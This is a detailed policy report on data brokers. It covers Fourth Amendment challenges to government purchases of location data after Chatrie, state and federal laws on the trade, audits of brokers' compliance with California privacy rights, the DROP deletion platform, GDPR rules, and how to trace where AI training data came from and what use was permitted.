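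In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that getting Location History data was a search. Location History was a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, answered that a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally fits easily into two hours, and that the police could pick those hours from a complete record. She added that nearly everything people do on a phone involves opting in to something. Google had also warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without the service, and its prompt omitted how often the service would record their location.

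Justice Gorsuch reached the same result for a different reason. He thinks the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test has no basis in the Constitution, and would have treated Location History as Chatrie's own property, like a diary left in someone else's care.

Justice Alito's dissent argued that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the data for its own business use, as the bank's customer had in 1976, and that the circle surrounded a public place. He also asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Venmo payments. The majority didn't answer, because its ruling covers only phone locations. The question matters for brokered data, much of which consists of purchases, addresses and guesses about people. Gilmore (2025) argues in *Law Enforcement’s Use of Commercially Acquired Information* that most of what agencies buy falls under the third-party doctrine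 because it is this kind of data.

The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie will probably gain nothing, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained under a warrant in good faith. Google has stored Location History on users' phones since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants, of which it received more than 11,000 in 2020. Police who can't get a list of phones from Google now have more reason to buy one from a broker.

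### The argument that buying is not searching

According to Lawfare, the government usually argues that officials should be able to buy commercially available data because anyone else can. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency said that *Carpenter* did not apply to its purchases of commercial data for intelligence. ICE has argued in a legal memo that the data it buys is different because it comes with an advertising ID instead of a name or phone number.

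The ICE argument is weak. In the Swiss test, AI agents named people from phone traces that didn't include names. The first batch of records in *Chatrie* had no names, but the U.S. Supreme Court still treated it as a step in the search.

Sobel (2024), in *Data Broker Sales and the Fourth Amendment*, makes a better argument. Sobel accepts that people can reasonably expect their location data to stay private, even after agreeing to an app's terms, but argues that the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, and that a purchase involves no government search. If someone opens a neighbour's parcel, finds illegal films, watches them all and gives them to the FBI, the FBI can watch them without a warrant, because a private person has already destroyed the neighbour's privacy. If that person hands over the films unwatched, the FBI needs a warrant. Sobel compares a broker to the person who watched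 the films, because the broker examined the data before willingly selling it, and the agency sees only what the broker already had.

The comparison doesn't fit a broker's file very well. Gravy Analytics handled so many records that probably no one there looked at where a particular woman slept, so processing her records was hardly equivalent to watching the film in the example. Sobel replies that an agency may learn more than the seller did if it starts from the same raw data. But Sobel concedes that searching the data may be a separate event from buying it under the Fourth Amendment. Neither Supreme Court ruling settles whether it is. If it is, an agency might lawfully buy a file and still need a warrant before using a language model to work out who in it is religious or ill.

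Sobel also argues that the government acts like any private customer when it buys something, so constitutional limits on its power to coerce people don't apply. Gilmore adds that *Carpenter* allows an exception for national security, but the Court left such cases undecided, and such an exception would not cover police investigating a burglary.

### The argument that it is

*Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) argues that paying for private information doesn't remove its protection. The police could not pay a contractor to take infrared photographs of the inside of a house, even though that would also be an ordinary purchase. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly compares such purchases to officers giving a landlord $100 for a tenant's key.

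These examples rebut the claim that the government can do what it likes as a customer, but not Sobel's whole argument. The contractor and the landlord act because the police asked them to, whereas a broker has usually collected its data before any agency shows an interest. That distinction is harder to apply to ICE's contracts for monitoring up to a million people than to purchases of existing data, because the contracts have the supplier collect new information about people the agency wants to watch. Sobel discusses a case in which a sheriff gave a company suspects' phone numbers and it returned their live locations. A judge allowed litigation to continue on the claim that the company was acting for the government. The ICE contracts look closer to that case than to a purchase of existing data.

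Tokson also disputes the claim that anyone can buy the data. Companies that track phones for the police often sell only to government and charge from several thousand to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Advertisers receive the data in large blocks without names. Tokson concludes that the data stays private in practice until an agency looks at it. Dorf on Law's *Government Purchases of Sensitive Private Data* (2021) argues that the purchase is therefore the government action that ends this privacy.

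This factual claim has become weaker. The reporters in Brussels got their location records as free samples, and AI agents can now name some of the people in such data cheaply. But Tokson's legal argument doesn't depend entirely on scarcity. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house because the general public did not use such devices, even though a private citizen could in theory have bought one. Few people buy location data to follow their neighbours, so the same reasoning could protect that data. That could change if cheap AI services make tracking people common.

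### What the wording of Chatrie suggests

The purchased data can be at least as revealing as the records in the two cases:

| | *Carpenter* | *Chatrie* | Purchase from a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the government gets the data | Court order to carriers | Warrant to Google | Contract |
| Period | Up to 127 days | Two hours | Potentially years |
| Precision | An area of 1/8 to 4 square miles | About 20 metres | Within 20 metres for 70% of points, according to X-Mode |
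| Is it a search? | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

Some of Kagan's wording favours the government. Near the start of the opinion, she writes that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" the information, which does not describe a purchase. But elsewhere she writes that a search occurs when police "acquire" the information or the government "accesses" it, and those words would also cover a purchase.

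The passage in Kagan's opinion that comes closest to addressing sales rejects the idea that people who use their phones normally are sharing information that can be "freely passed on to the government". That wording could cover voluntary sales, since a company can pass data on without being forced to. But Kagan was explaining why phone users keep their expectation of privacy, not describing which ways of getting the data count as searches. Alito, in dissent, reads the new rule even more broadly, as requiring a warrant whenever a company gives police phone location data, however little. A dissenting judge has a reason to make the majority's rule sound sweeping, so his reading is weaker evidence of what the rule means.

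One difference between the two kinds of data might help the government. Kagan compared Location History to a personal journal that users could read and edit, whereas most people have never seen a broker's record of their movements. This would make Gorsuch's property argument harder to apply to brokers' records. It is less of a problem for the majority's approach, because the Court protected Carpenter's cell-tower records even though he had probably never seen them either.

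*Chatrie* therefore badly weakens the argument that app users have given up their privacy, at least for location data, but it doesn't affect the argument that the Fourth Amendment applies only when the government compels someone or carries out the search itself. The critics have the better reading of the Court's reasoning, since a month of someone's location data reveals the same things whether an agency buys it or demands it. But a lower court could reasonably limit the ruling to demands. Even NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, which is advice to defence lawyers from the lawyers' association that litigated the case, suggests only that the ruling could help to limit access through data brokers.

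### Why courts have not settled it

In *Surveillance for Sale*, written after the ruling, Resch found no court that had squarely decided whether buying location data is a search. The question rarely reaches a judge because defendants often have no way of knowing that purchased data led investigators to them. The terms of Locate X, a phone-tracking tool that several agencies have bought, forbid customers from using the data as the basis for a warrant or citing it in court documents.

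Tokson describes how this worked in San Luis, Arizona. ICE used Venntel's data to spot phones crossing the border at a closed KFC, probably through a tunnel, and told the local police. The police stopped the owner's car, found drugs and attributed the stop to an "equipment violation". ICE then got a search warrant and found the tunnel. The police kept the phone tracking out of their records, so a defence lawyer reading them would not have known to challenge it.

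If a court decided that a purchase is a search, agencies might find it hard to get warrants for bulk data at all. A warrant has to describe what police are looking for and why they expect to find it, and there is no probable cause to search every phone in a city. In 2024, a federal appeals court with authority over Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional. *3rd party doctrine* (Cushing, August 2026) reported that a second federal judge in Mississippi had refused the FBI warrants for data on every phone that had used certain cell towers. Both rulings concern warrants, not purchases, but they suggest that requiring a warrant could in practice ban many government purchases of bulk data.

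### The gap in the 1986 law

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bars companies that provide communications or data storage to the public from voluntarily giving their customers' records to a government body, with exceptions such as emergencies and customer consent. But it lets those companies give private parties any records other than the contents of messages. The act doesn't generally cover brokers, because they provide no such service to the people in their files.

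An email company therefore can't sell the FBI a list of when a customer logged in and from which IP address, but under this act it can sell the list to a broker, who can sell it to the FBI. Other laws or the company's promises may forbid the sale to the broker, and telecommunications rules restrict what phone carriers do with location data. A weather app may fall outside the act because its main service is neither communication nor storage. Congress wrote the act before the web existed, when few companies other than phone and computer services held such records.

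### The agencies' own rules

Without a ruling or a statute, the main limits on purchases are rules that agencies write for themselves. For sensitive data, the intelligence agencies' 2024 framework for commercially available information requires an agency to record why it wants the data, assess the privacy risks and choose safeguards, such as limits on who can search it. The framework does not require a judge's approval.

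The extra steps apply only if an agency decides the data is sensitive, and the framework doesn't put a number on a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information. Suppose an agency buys a file on foreign shipping companies that includes the names and home addresses of 20,000 Americans. One lawyer could call that substantial, while another could call it a tiny part of a file with ten million entries. A fixed number would be arbitrary, but an outsider could check whether an agency had followed it.

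Some internal rules are more specific. The Defense Intelligence Agency moves location points inside the US into a separate database, which staff need special approval to search. But the Department of Homeland Security has a poor record of enforcing its rules. Its inspector general reported in 2023 that three of its agencies, including ICE and CBP, had bought and used phone-location data without following the department's privacy policies. CBP's logs recorded more than 55,000 queries in two years. One CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers, and the inspector general thought CBP was unlikely to have discovered this through its own oversight.

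ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped using such data. In autumn 2025, it signed a $2.3 million contract with another supplier, PenLink, for tools that include phone-location search, according to Resch. An agency that stops voluntarily can start again. Presidential directives, such as the June 2026 national security memorandum on AI, have the same weakness because a president can replace them without asking Congress.

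### Bills in Congress

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed the gap in the 1986 law. It would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from obtaining location data and certain other records from brokers "in exchange for anything of value", a phrase broad enough to cover swaps and subscriptions. Agencies could still have demanded the records with a court order. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended.

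Sobel and Gilmore both object, as ODNI's advisers did, that hostile governments could go on buying Americans' data while American agencies could not. This is a better reason to restrict foreign sales, which both also support, than to let the FBI buy the data. A stronger objection is that agencies would lose useful leads, because early in an investigation police may not have the probable cause that a warrant requires. Gilmore describes how a commercial database helped identify one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 and later helped catch a sniper in the Washington area. But police in Missouri who bought phone-location data while investigating a murder spent their effort reconstructing a month of an innocent babysitter's movements.

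Sobel would instead let agencies buy data but would regulate how they search it. A rule could require officials to get a warrant before looking up a person, except in emergencies. This would preserve some of the leads, but the agency would still hold records on millions of people, which hackers could steal. The rule would also have to define a search carefully, because an official who asks a language model for everyone likely to attend a protest gets a list of people without looking up any of them by name.

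The broader Government Surveillance Reform Act would require warrants for buying Americans' sensitive data and would also change Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Its supporters hoped to attach these limits to the renewal of Section 702, which was due to expire in April 2026. Opponents of the wider reforms argue that warrants would slow urgent intelligence work, so combining the two subjects increased opposition to the rules on purchases.

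Congress passed several short extensions but no reform, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. A special court had approved the government's procedures in March, and collection under that approval can probably continue until about March 2027, which reduced the pressure the lapse put on lawmakers. The lapse doesn't affect purchases from brokers, because agencies never needed Section 702 to make them.

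### Montana's law

In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by law. Its state and local officials may not pay for certain electronic records, including precise locations, the contents of messages and sensitive data about health or religion. Officials can still get these records with a warrant, an investigative subpoena from a court or the person's consent.

Privacy advocates object that a subpoena is easier to get than a warrant, so the law falls short of what *Carpenter* requires for location records. Still, police have to justify the request to a judge, which they don't have to do when they buy the data. The larger limitation is that a state can't control federal agencies. The FBI can still buy the location of a phone in Montana, and if it passed on a lead, as ICE did in San Luis, the local police would have the lead without buying any data themselves.

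## Why do consent and opt-out rights not stop the trade?

Consent and opt-out rights fail mainly because they require people to deal with companies they have never heard of. Someone who installs an app agrees to certain uses by one company, and that agreement rarely covers what a broker's customer does with the data years later. American privacy laws mostly let companies sell data until the person objects, but many brokers ignore opt-out requests or make them hard to send. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a single request to ask every registered broker to delete their data, though brokers didn't have to start processing these requests until August. The requests don't cover public records, companies that sell their own customers' data, or most buyers that already have a copy.

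### What valid consent requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) both recognize consent only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must do something that clearly signals agreement, and accepting general terms of use is not enough. The UK Court of Appeal has confirmed that courts judge consent objectively, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026). That should help a company with a clear consent screen, but not a broker that never showed the person one.

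Suppose a man let a fitness app record his runs in 2019 and agreed that its partners could use the data for advertising. The app's maker sold the data to a broker, which now sells its archive to a developer training a model to predict illness. His consent was not specific to that use, which nobody had in mind in 2019, and he was not informed about either buyer. A broader clause, such as "for any business purpose", would not meet the requirement that consent be specific.

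A data broker could ask an app user for consent again, but it may have only an advertising ID and no way to reach them. The user can't easily withdraw consent either. Deleting the app stops it from collecting new data, but doesn't notify the companies that hold the old data.

American law often doesn't require consent. The CCPA lets a company sell an adult's data until that person opts out. It also limits the purposes for which companies may use data, and California used this rule to penalise General Motors for selling driving data. *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage* (Francis, 2026) describes the case as one about purpose limitation and collecting no more data than necessary. Such a rule can stop a resale even if the driver never objected.

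### The UC Irvine audit

California gives people the right to ask a company what data it collects about them and what it sells. They can also ask the company to correct or delete that data, stop selling it, and limit the use of sensitive information.

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine tested one of these rights, the right to see one's own data, on all 543 brokers in California's 2024 registry. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* describes how one researcher, a California resident, spent about seven months requesting their own data from the brokers. The team chose access requests because these should make a broker search its records, whereas a broker can claim to have deleted data without proving it.

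The researcher sent requests to only 454 of the 543 entries. Fifty of the others were duplicates, and 29 had problems such as a dead website, an email address that bounced or a demand for notarised papers. Of the 454 brokers, 195 (43%) never answered, including 69 that had confirmed receiving the request. Counting the 29 as failures too raises the share to about 46%. Another 5% of the 454 answered after the 45-day legal limit.

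Most of the brokers that replied said they had no data on the researcher, and only 22 sent any. Five of these apparently returned only details from the request itself, and six sent a copy of a public LinkedIn profile. One sent car insurance records that revealed seven of the eight characters of a housemate's driving licence number.

To make the requests, the researcher had to give brokers new personal data. Forty-five asked for sensitive proof of identity, such as a government ID, a selfie or a Social Security number. Six asked for the full Social Security number, and four of those never replied. Four brokers added the researcher's email address to their marketing lists, although the law forbids that use.

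One person's requests can't show how much data brokers hold on people in general. A broker that reported having nothing may have been right, may have left out public information (which the law allows), or may not have looked. The missing replies are stronger evidence, because the law required brokers to answer whether or not they held any data.

### The Stanford audit

Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the 522 brokers in the 2025 registry. By 1 July 2025, each broker had to publish how many requests of five kinds it had received in the previous year. The researchers read every broker's privacy policy before the deadline and again at least 45 days after it. Only 9% of brokers had published all the required figures, and 45% had published none.

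This figure covers only the duty to publish statistics, so Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026) is too broad in calling it the share of brokers "fully complying with the law". A broker could meet that duty and still refuse every request, or delete data promptly and publish nothing. Brokers that fail to publish also face no fine for it.

The researchers then examined the request pages of 250 brokers and weighted the results to represent all 522:

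| What they found | Share of brokers |
|---|---|
| No way to use at least one of the six rights | 43% |
| Separate forms for different requests | 43% |
| Proof of identity required where the law forbids it | 37% |
| Excessive information to search or scroll through | 30% |
| A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs | 21% |
| Requests for sensitive or hard-to-find information | 20% |
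| Broken links or contact details | 10% |

Overall, 64% of brokers had at least one feature that made requests harder, such as a CAPTCHA or repeated forms. On one opt-out page, the researchers had to solve eight CAPTCHAs in a row.

The 43% figure for brokers missing a right is unrelated to the 43% that ignored the Irvine requests. It also overstates the problem with deletion, since 88% of brokers let people request deletion and 84% let them opt out of sales. Brokers that published figures said they fulfilled more than 80% of most kinds of request, but nobody had checked those figures.

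### Few requests, or few ways to ask?

A quarter of California's brokers, 145 of about 570, told the state that they received no deletion requests in 2024. Another 130 reported fewer than 100, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026). Cuebiq, a location broker, reported 26 million requests. Some of the zeros may represent answers left blank, as they did in the 2025 registry.

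Low numbers of deletion requests are poor evidence that people are content, because people can't send a request to a broker they don't know exists. Few iPhone users limited tracking when the option was buried in the phone's settings, but many more did once each app had to ask them. This suggests that consumers want more control than Jason Bier, a lawyer at the broker Adstra, believes. He doubts that younger people will take up deletion and sees a "disconnect" between what regulators think consumers want and what they really want.

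Difficult request pages may also reduce the number of requests brokers get. In the Stanford sample, 55% of the brokers with fewer requests didn't offer all six rights, compared with 18% of those with more. Low demand could also explain the link, since a broker that gets few requests has little reason to build a proper form.

### One request to every broker

California's Delete Act replaces hundreds of separate requests with one. It also strengthens the right itself. The ordinary right to delete covers only information that a business collected from the person, as the California Legislature notes, and brokers get most of their data from someone else. The state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, works as follows:

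1. The person proves that they live in California through a separate state system, which tells DROP only whether they passed.
2. They enter details such as their name, email address and phone number, and can add an advertising ID or their car's identification number. DROP immediately hashes these details, turning them into scrambled codes.
3. They send the request to every registered broker, or leave some out.
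4. At least every 45 days, each broker downloads the lists of codes, puts its own records into the same format, hashes them and looks for matches.
5. The broker has 45 days to delete the data of anyone who matches, including inferences, unless an exemption applies. If it can't verify a request, it must treat it as an opt-out from sales. It then reports the result, which the person can see on the platform.

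DROP opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. People need to ask only once, because brokers must keep checking the list against any data they acquire later. From 2028, an independent auditor must examine each broker every three years. California has also passed a law shortening the 45-day cycle to 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

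Hashing protects the people on the list, but it lets brokers find only exact matches. If a broker has only someone's old email address and that person enters the new one, the codes will differ. Many location brokers' records carry only an advertising ID, which is optional on DROP. The Irvine researchers point out that iPhone users have to download another company's app to see their ID. Location histories are among the most revealing records that brokers sell, and they may be among the hardest to delete.

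### Use and enforcement so far

More than 550,000 people had signed up by early October 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). That is about 1.4% of California's population. Of those who signed up, 99% had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. The regulator says these results cover the "first three months", but it published them only two months after processing began, so many requests were probably still pending.

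These numbers are encouraging for a new system. But the platform has more than 650 brokers, so 100 deletions could mean that most brokers found no match, claimed an exemption or had not finished. Brokers also report these results themselves, and the first compulsory audits are more than a year away.

Enforcement has mostly concerned brokers that failed to register. In August 2026, CalPrivacy fined LocateSmarter, a data analytics company in Iowa, about $110,000 and Cybba, a marketing company, $52,400. Cybba was the fourteenth broker it had penalised for not registering, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California's DROP Era Enforcement Begins* (2026). In September, CalPrivacy announced that it had ordered SalesIntel, a Virginia company that identifies visitors to business websites, to pay a fine and start using DROP (CalPrivacy, 2026).

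The Delete Act sets a fine of $200 per day for each deletion request a broker ignores, so a broker that ignored 1,000 valid requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. Brokers have asked the regulator to limit enforcement during the first year. People generally can't sue a broker for ignoring a request, so the threat of fines depends on how many cases the regulator has the staff to bring.

### Does deletion reach buyers and trained models?

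Under California's Delete Act, a data broker must pass a deletion request on to its partners, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Civil Code to include provisions on data collection and deletion*. These partners are service providers and contractors, such as a company that stores the broker's files. An insurer that bought a copy of the data for its own use is a customer, so the Act doesn't require the broker to recall that copy. If the buyer is a registered broker, it gets the same request through DROP, the state's deletion platform.

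The law is less clear about trained models. Since 2025, California's definition of personal information has included information held in AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information", so a person could argue that a broker must also remove their data from its own models. But a model that only turns a list of purchases into a score may not contain anyone's information in that sense. An AI developer that bought the file and doesn't resell personal data isn't a broker, so it receives no DROP request and can leave its model unchanged.

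### What the exemptions let through

Even a broker that processes every request correctly can keep some data:

| Exemption | What it lets through |
|---|---|
| Publicly available information | Property deeds, professional licences and facts the person made public, which people-search sites can keep selling |
| First-party data | Sales by an app or shop of its own customers' data, until each customer tells it to stop |
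| De-identified and aggregate data | Records that supposedly can't be linked to a person, and group statistics |
| Data under federal credit-reporting law | Credit reports and many background checks |
| Data under federal financial privacy law | Customer information from banks and lenders |
| Data needed for certain purposes | Records a broker reasonably needs for security, some research or a legal duty |

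The public-records exemption is hard to remove because brokers could argue that a ban on repeating public facts violates their free speech rights. But a file that combines a person's deed, licence and court records reveals more than any one of them. Connecticut's 2026 law therefore doesn't treat profiles compiled from government records as public information.

In New Jersey, companies that sell their own customers' data to brokers must register, as brokers do, and the largest sellers and brokers pay $1.5 million a year. Registration makes these sales easier to see but doesn't stop them. The same law does ban selling sensitive data.

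AI weakens the exemption for de-identified data more than any other. A file with advertising IDs doesn't qualify in California, because the state counts those IDs as personal information. A seller could replace them with random numbers and call the file de-identified, but the locations it records might still identify someone, as the Swiss test of AI agents showed.

### The withdrawn credit-reporting rule

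The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 restricts who can get reports used to decide on credit, insurance or employment, and lets people see their reports and dispute errors. In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule to apply the act to many more brokers. The rule would have covered brokers that sold information about people's income, debts or credit history, whatever the buyer planned to do with it. It would also have covered names, addresses and Social Security numbers that credit bureaus sell separately from credit reports.

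The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025. A credit-industry association had argued that the bureau lacked the data to justify the rule and that the rule would disrupt policing and fraud prevention. Under existing law, an estimate of someone's income may be part of a regulated report when a lender buys it to decide on a loan, but fall outside that law when an advertiser buys it to choose whom to target.

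### Sales to foreign adversaries

The limits on foreign sales are stricter than most American consumer privacy laws. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, a federal law of April 2024, forbids brokers to provide Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or companies they control. It covers 16 kinds of data, including precise location and a person's activity across websites. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC warned 13 brokers in February 2026 but had not brought a case by July, according to Francis. Morrison Foerster's *Data Brokers Face Complex Compliance Patchwork* (2026) reports that the FTC has signalled that enforcing the act is a priority.

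A Justice Department rule adds Cuba and Venezuela to the restricted countries and covers bulk sales of sensitive data. It applies when a file covers more than a set number of Americans, which ranges from 100 to 100,000 depending on the type of data. Removing names or encrypting the file doesn't exempt it. An American company that sells such data to other foreign buyers must bar them by contract from reselling it to the restricted countries, and must report known or suspected violations.

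The Justice Department's rule treats "anonymous" data as dangerous, whereas consumer law often exempts it. The rule is more realistic, because AI can easily identify the people in such data. But the rule doesn't cover ordinary domestic sales, and the contracts it requires are hard to enforce once a file has passed through several resellers.

### Is European law stronger?

The GDPR is stronger as written. Each company that decides how to use personal data needs its own legal basis, so a broker can't assume that an app's permission covers it. A broker without consent often relies on *legitimate interest*. The broker must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh that interest.

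In October 2024, the EU's highest court ruled on a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to a sports retailer and a gambling company. The court held that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, but only if the sale is strictly necessary. It pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. A broker usually can't ask the people whose data it sells, but that doesn't make its sales necessary.

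The GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation* also restricts reuse. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, a company must consider how the two are connected, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the likely consequences and any safeguards. A fitness app could probably use records of runs to fix its distance estimates. Selling those records to train a model that predicts illness would be much harder to justify.

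These rules haven't stopped the trade, as the free samples of Belgian location data showed. Scholars have argued that brokers' business models are incompatible with the GDPR, but regulators have mostly investigated brokers one at a time, without a registry that lists them. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that some academics want Europe to copy California's registry. The GDPR requires companies that get people's data from elsewhere to inform those people, usually within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

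In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The proposal confirms that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, subject to the balancing test and an unconditional right to object. That right is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a developer bought their data.

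Another change would treat information as personal only for companies that have means reasonably likely to identify the person. A broker could then argue that its phone traces aren't personal data because it doesn't know whose they are. In February 2026, Europe's data-protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. The changes can't take effect unless the European Parliament and the member states agree to them.

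### The industry's case for accountability

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Data Brokers and Proportionate Regulation* (2026) argues that uniform restrictions would eliminate useful services and that outright bans would drive harmful practices "underground". The point about useful services is reasonable, since a deletion rule without exceptions could help a fraudster erase evidence. The point about bans is weaker because a large insurer probably wouldn't buy from an illegal seller, even if a stalker might.

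The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, agrees with many critics that consent puts too much of the burden on individuals. It proposes making brokers responsible for their customers instead. *Data Stewardship and Accountability* (2026) recommends that brokers verify who owns a prospective client, ask what the data is for, limit access to that purpose and cut off clients that break the terms. It also describes companies that plant made-up records in their files. If a letter arrives for a person who doesn't exist, the broker can tell that a client has misused or resold the file.

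Such checks might have caught some of the X-Mode customers that resold location data. They don't stop a broker from selling a guess about someone's illness to a known client under a valid contract. Most of the think tank's examples also come from unnamed companies, so outsiders can't check how well the methods work.

States can require such checks. From January 2027, Vermont will require brokers to verify a buyer's identity and stated purpose, and to refuse the sale if they have reasonable grounds to expect illegal use. Other states have banned some sales. Maryland prohibits the sale of sensitive data, and Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut prohibit the sale of precise location data. These bans protect even people who have never heard of a data broker. Francis warns that they could also disrupt traffic analysis and disaster relief, though much of that work could use counts of people instead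 of records of each person's movements.

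## Can the origin and permissions of training data be traced?

Outsiders can rarely trace purchased training data back to the people it describes, and they usually can't find out which company sold it. California and the European Union now make AI developers publish summaries of their training data, but OpenAI and Google describe their private datasets in a sentence or two and name no suppliers. A buyer could learn much more by demanding that each file come with a *provenance record*, which documents where the data came from, who handled it and which uses people permitted. Such a record can keep a person's permission attached to their data when someone resells or merges files, but not after someone trains a model on the data or generates a synthetic copy.

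### What a record has to contain

From 2027, Vermont will require brokers to check their buyers. A careful buyer also has to check the broker, but a contract's promise of "all necessary consents" gives the buyer nothing to verify. The record below contains details a buyer could verify. It describes an invented dataset that includes data from the phone of the woman in Columbus who installed a weather app.

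| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Ohio phone locations, March 2025, 40,000 phones |
| Original source | A weather app, version 5.2, through an SDK |
| Legal basis | Consent |
| Consent text | Location notice, version 3, with the full wording and a picture of the screen |
| Permission codes | One per phone, leading to the app maker's log of who saw the notice and what they chose |
| Handlers | App maker; broker (from 1 April 2025); reseller (from 9 April 2025), with a contract number for each transfer |
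| Changes | The broker deleted points with an error above 100 metres |
| Permitted uses | Forecasts, local advertising, traffic counts |
| Prohibited uses | Health predictions, sale to governments, training of general-purpose AI |
| Expiry | 31 March 2026 |
| Withdrawal | Weekly list of withdrawn codes; each handler deletes the data, tells its buyers and confirms |

The permission codes matter most because, without them, the reseller knows that 40,000 people saw a notice but can't tell which of them later changed their minds.

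The record needs to include the wording of the notice because companies keep changing it. Tao and colleagues found 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy between February 2021 and June 2025, or a new one every two or three months. A record that refers only to "the privacy policy" doesn't show what a particular person agreed to.

Some accurate records would contain no consent text. A European broker that relies on legitimate interest would attach its balancing test instead. An American broker might have to write "none, but the person has not opted out", so the buyer would at least know what it was getting.

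A withdrawal of permission has to pass through the same companies as the data, and some will get lost on the way. If each company passes on 90% of the withdrawals it receives, only 73% will reach a developer three transfers away. This is why the record has a place for each handler to confirm the deletion.

### Following one person's permission

Suppose the reseller also buys a drugstore's loyalty-card file and matches 6,000 of the phones to customers. It trains a model on the merged file to score each person's risk of heart disease. Then it trains a generator to produce records of 50,000 invented people with similar movements and purchases, and sells those records to an AI developer.

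| Version of the data | What the record can still show | Where the link to the woman's permission breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | Her code leads to the notice she saw and the choice she made | It holds while the app maker keeps its log |
| Merged file | Her row can carry two codes, one for locations and one for purchases | When the reseller drops the codes or matches her phone to somebody else's purchases |
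| Heart disease score | Her score can carry the codes of the data behind it | Inside the model, which combines what it learnt from all 6,000 people |
| Synthetic file | The generator and the file it learnt from | In every row, because none of the invented people is her |

When a reseller merges data from two sources, the merged file should inherit only the uses that both sources allow, and the earlier of the two expiry dates. For example, if a drugstore's customers agreed to advertising and product research until the end of 2027, but the other source excludes product research and expires in March 2026, the reseller may use the merged data only for advertising, and only until March 2026. If the reseller writes a new licence for the merged file, it can easily grant more than anyone agreed to.

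The heart disease score breaks the weather app's terms, and anyone who read the record would see that. If the terms had allowed the score and the woman later withdrew her permission, the reseller could find and delete her score, but it couldn't identify what the model had learned from her data. Her permission also wouldn't cover people who never installed the app, even though the model can score them too.

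The record for a synthetic file can describe only the dataset as a whole. To honour someone's withdrawal of consent, the reseller would have to retrain the generator without their row and replace every copy it had sold. The reseller may not think it has to, because sellers often treat synthetic data as containing nothing personal. But contestants in a Vector Institute competition identified many of the bank records used to generate synthetic tables.

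### California's AB 2013

No law requires AI developers to publish a record like this. The closest American rule is AB 2013, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include personal information. The law covers systems released since 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. It doesn't mention consent, expiry or withdrawal.

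It also doesn't clearly require a separate answer for each dataset. A developer could truthfully report that it licenses some data and that some of its data includes personal information. A reader would still not know whether the developer had bought personal data, because the licensed data might be a newspaper archive and the personal information might come from scraped forum posts.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long and covers all the company's systems at once. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its data "may include personal information". It says it "partners" with others to access data, but never uses the words "purchased" or "licensed". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes Anthropic's first disclosure as similarly general.

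California's training data disclosure law sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), legislative staff expected the state to enforce it through its general unfair competition law. Nobody has yet established how short a summary of training data can be and still comply.

A court may still block California's law. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The judge treated the training data summaries the law requires as probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily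 than political speech. Popular AI reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. One of the appeals judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

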